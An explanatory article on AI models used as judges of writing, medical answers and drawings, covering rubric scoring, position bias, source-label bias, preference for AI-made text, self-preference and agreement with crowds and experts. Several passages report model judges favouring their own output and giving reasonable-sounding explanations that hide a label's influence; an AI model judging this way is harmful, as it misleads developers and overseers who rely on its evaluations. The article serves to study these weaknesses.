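Expert raters are slow and expensive, and lay raters miss errors, so researchers often have an AI model judge the output instead. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 chatbots 3,000 requests each to test whether the answers help people stay in control of their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 rated all 75,000 answers, and 468 recruited people also rated 900 of them.

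### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt containing the original request, one or more answers, and instructions for judging them. It returns a score or a choice, often with a short explanation.

HumanAgencyBench scores answers using a rubric in the rater's prompt that lists faults and the points to deduct for each. In one task, a student asks for help with a problem but does not want to be told the solution. An answer starts with 10 points, loses 7 if it gives the solution and 4 if it asks no guiding questions, and cannot fall below zero. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the rubric's introduction or shuffled the list of faults, the scores barely changed (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.9).

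Other judges choose the better of two answers, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) examined 27 sets of comparisons by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the set.

Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders. This stops position from favouring one side, but it also pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose position decides 40% of pairs, the median in Żatuchin's data, and the judge picks the AI text in 80% of the others. The AI's measured win rate is then 68% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80%).

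### Swapped labels on Queneau's stories

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), since renamed *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin tested whether source labels sway model judges as they sway people. They chose 30 of Queneau's 99 versions of a story about a quarrel on a bus, each in a different style, using Barbara Wright's English translation. GPT-4 then rewrote the plainest version in the same 30 styles, and 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched a given style.

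| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and true labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, the models were evenly split. An experiment with only true labels would have suggested that they thought Queneau's passages much better.

The shift was 2.5 times as large for the models as for people. People shifted by about 14 percentage points, and all 13 models shifted by more. The smallest shift among the models was about 20 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and the largest was about 68, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some people may have overlooked or doubted the labels, which would make their shift smaller.

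The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame may have increased the effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shifts were about as large as with the original labels. They did not repeat the test with people, so Queneau's name may explain part of the 13.7-point shift among human judges. Every labelled pair also carried both labels, so the results cannot show whether the AI label put judges off or the human label attracted them.

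In a second study, 14 models each compared passages written by all 14 models with Queneau's. They chose the AI passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when they were swapped, a shift of 25.8 points. The effect therefore isn't limited to GPT-4's writing.

One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a certain letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation has no "e", but GPT-4's version has nine. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were true and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped, which gave it the human label. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often with the human label (6 of 33 cases) than with the AI label (12 of 31), though chance could explain that difference.

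For the Cockney version, the models chose GPT-4's text 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with swapped labels. The explanations praised Wright's phonetic spelling when the labels were true, but one called her text "nearly incomprehensible" after the swap. A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check its fairness could easily miss the label's influence, because each explanation sounds reasonable on its own.

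Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this deference from human writing and from training on human preferences. They did not compare models before and after such training, so this remains a guess.

### Why labels swayed some models and not others

In the experiment with news comments, labels affected people's ratings much more than models' ratings. Nahar and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of the same comments under the same labels as the human participants. Labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels produced significantly different ratings. The models' ratings stayed about as stable when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the models to act as experts, so prompt wording probably does not explain why these results conflict with the Princeton study.

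The task is a more likely reason. A model can find a logical fallacy by examining the argument, but which passage sounds more like Cockney is partly a matter of taste. The lipogram seems to be an exception, since anyone can check it by looking for the letter "e", but language models of that period were poor at tasks involving single letters, so the judges may not have been able to check it reliably.

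The response format may also matter. The Princeton judges had to pick one of two passages, which can magnify a slight preference for human authors. Nahar and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5 instead.

Labels can still bias a judge that assigns scores. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with statements on social and political topics. The models gave similar ratings when they saw no source, but all four agreed less with the same statements when the researchers attributed them to Chinese people.

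AI models that rate research papers also react to labels. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every judge gave lower ratings to papers that named an AI as the author. A note that people had used AI for help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The penalty for AI authorship ranged from 0.22 points for Haiku, which wrote a review before rating, to 4.12 for Flash, which gave only a rating. Writing a review first may weaken the effect, but these two figures come from different models. The Princeton judges chose first and explained afterwards.

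Newer models also rate work higher when it is labeled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, and the models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. The average score was 4.9 when the label read "your own selection" and 4.5 when it read "another language model", regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten models gave higher scores when the selection was labeled as their own.

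Model generation alone therefore cannot explain why the Princeton judges followed labels and the fallacy judges mostly did not. The task and the form of the answer are more likely explanations, but neither team tested its models on the other's task.

### A taste for AI-made work

Some model judges favour unlabelled AI work that people like less. Rondini and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same drawings and instructions as their human raters, who had scored human drawings clearly above AI ones. GPT-4o scored every kind of drawing higher than people did, especially the AI ones, and its scores for human and AI drawings did not differ significantly overall. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.13 for originality and 0.44 for aesthetics.

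The researchers then added examples with human ratings to the prompt. The correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, and GPT-4o ranked artists, non-artists and the two kinds of AI picture in the same order as people had. GPT-4o may have learned from the examples what people find creative. It may instead have learned only to give low scores to pictures that look computer-made, which would also raise the correlations.

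Switching between human and model raters can reverse the result for text as well. Żatuchin reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product.

| Who chose | GPT-4's description over the human one | GPT-3.5's description over the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 77% to 95% | 55% to 76% |
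| People | 36% | 29% |

A shop that used any of these models as its judge would conclude that AI writes better product descriptions than people, the opposite of what it would conclude from asking people. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may differ. The preference for AI text also depends on the material, since the Princeton judges split evenly between GPT-4 and Queneau without labels.

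### Whether models favour their own output

An AI judge that rates AI writing too highly in general gives all AI systems an advantage over people, and one that rates its own writing too highly also distorts comparisons between AI systems.

The product descriptions show little sign of the second bias, a model's preference for its own text. Each of the five models had judged descriptions by all five, and Żatuchin found that they chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and another model's 77.5% of the time. Across products, research abstracts and film summaries, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has an interest in the result, but the data are public.

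Other researchers have found larger effects in both directions. In *UDA* (2025), models judged answers to requests from the ArenaHard test. One model rated its own answers 90% higher than other judges did, and another rated its own 38% lower.

A model may also rate its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for an answer's real quality. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 8 and other models' answers an average of 7, while experts give the same two sets 7.6 and 7. Quality then explains 0.6 points of the model's one-point preference for itself, and the other 0.4 may be bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model that also allows for some judges being stricter than others, and still finds that models favour their own answers and those of related models.

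In the experiment with story ingredients, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others when it saw no labels, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points above. But most judges liked Kimi's selections too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion as one of two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average preference for a model's own work was 0.003 points. This does not rule out self-preference in prose, because the models only picked ready-made sentences from a list and so had no writing style of their own to recognize.

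Self-preference therefore seems to vary from model to model. Żatuchin cites a 2026 test of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that one model's self-preference decides the result, but it doesn't correct for a preference for AI text that they all share.

### Agreement with a crowd

A model can match the average opinion of a crowd better than most of the crowd's members do. In HumanAgencyBench, about five people rated each of the 900 answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between o3's scores and the crowd's average, but 0.32 between one person's scores and the average of the others.

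Individual human ratings contain a lot of noise, such as a moment's inattention or an unusually strict reading of the rubric, and averaging removes much of it. A model that applies the rubric the same way every time will therefore be closer to the average than a typical person, even if its judgment is no better.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating crowdworkers' ratings as the correct answer. Where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3. But they wrote the rubric o3 applied, so their judgment is not independent.

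A model judge's agreement with lay raters is weak evidence that it agrees with experts, because the two groups may want different things. Suppose lay and expert raters choose the same text in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with the lay raters in 90. If its ten disagreements with the lay raters are all in pairs where the two groups agree, it matches the experts in only 60 pairs. If they are all in pairs where the groups differ, it matches the experts in 80.

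Lay readers and trained writers sometimes disagree about which side is better. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups judge the quality of prose, lay readers preferred the prompted AI's writing, while trained writers preferred the human writing. An AI judge that matched those lay readers perfectly would rate the AI as the better writer.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of lay users and experts. GPT-4 chose between two AI answers to each of 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 64% and with psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 points in each field,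 or one question out of 25.

One of the experts, a psychologist, called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. As the judge, GPT-4 often missed such dangers, and it tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few questions, and newer models have more medical knowledge than GPT-4 did.

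### Agreement with experts

Newer AI judges match doctors on some tasks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score answers to medical cases with the rubrics physicians had used.

| Cases | Physicians' agreement with each other | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer (teaching cases) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
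| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| NEJM case records | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Patient management | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes the models look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best of the three models for each task, and a hospital would not know in advance which one to use. On the landmark cases, where Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the physicians only about 30% of the time. The models did not systematically favour their own answers on the four tasks where the researchers tested for this.

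Having several models vote does not remove a bias they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when judging whether an answer showed appropriate uncertainty. The clinicians agreed on only 74% of the 50 answers, so how wrong the models were depends partly on which clinician is right.

Detailed guidance from experts can bring an AI judge's ratings closer to their own. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists in fields such as intelligence and journalism about how they assess AI answers on the news, and turned their reasoning into written rules. Two other experts then applied the rules to the sources cited in the answers. These two agreed well with each other on the type of source (alpha 0.83) and somewhat less on whether a state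 controlled it (0.69).

A model judge given the same rules had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.97 on these two questions. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds, so it cannot be compared with an alpha. The experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 score was 0.86 on whether an answer was politically neutral.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write their own rules without expert help. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. But the agents did not have the experts' definitions of a bad source, so part of the gap comes from that missing information rather than poor judgment. Even the guided judge's scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores.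 The researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such judges.

Experts' scores can also serve as training data. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for 93 answers to just two landmark cases. Its agreement with the physicians on other landmark cases rose from 46% to 61%. Adding five scored examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning helped on some tasks and hurt on others, whereas in the picture study examples helped on every measure.

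A judge trained this way also learns the physicians' scoring habits. In one case, the judge gave full marks to a GPT-5 diagnosis that Buckley and colleagues considered borderline, and they suspected it had copied the physicians' leniency. They suggest retraining such a judge on specialists' scores to see whether conclusions based on generalists' ratings still hold.
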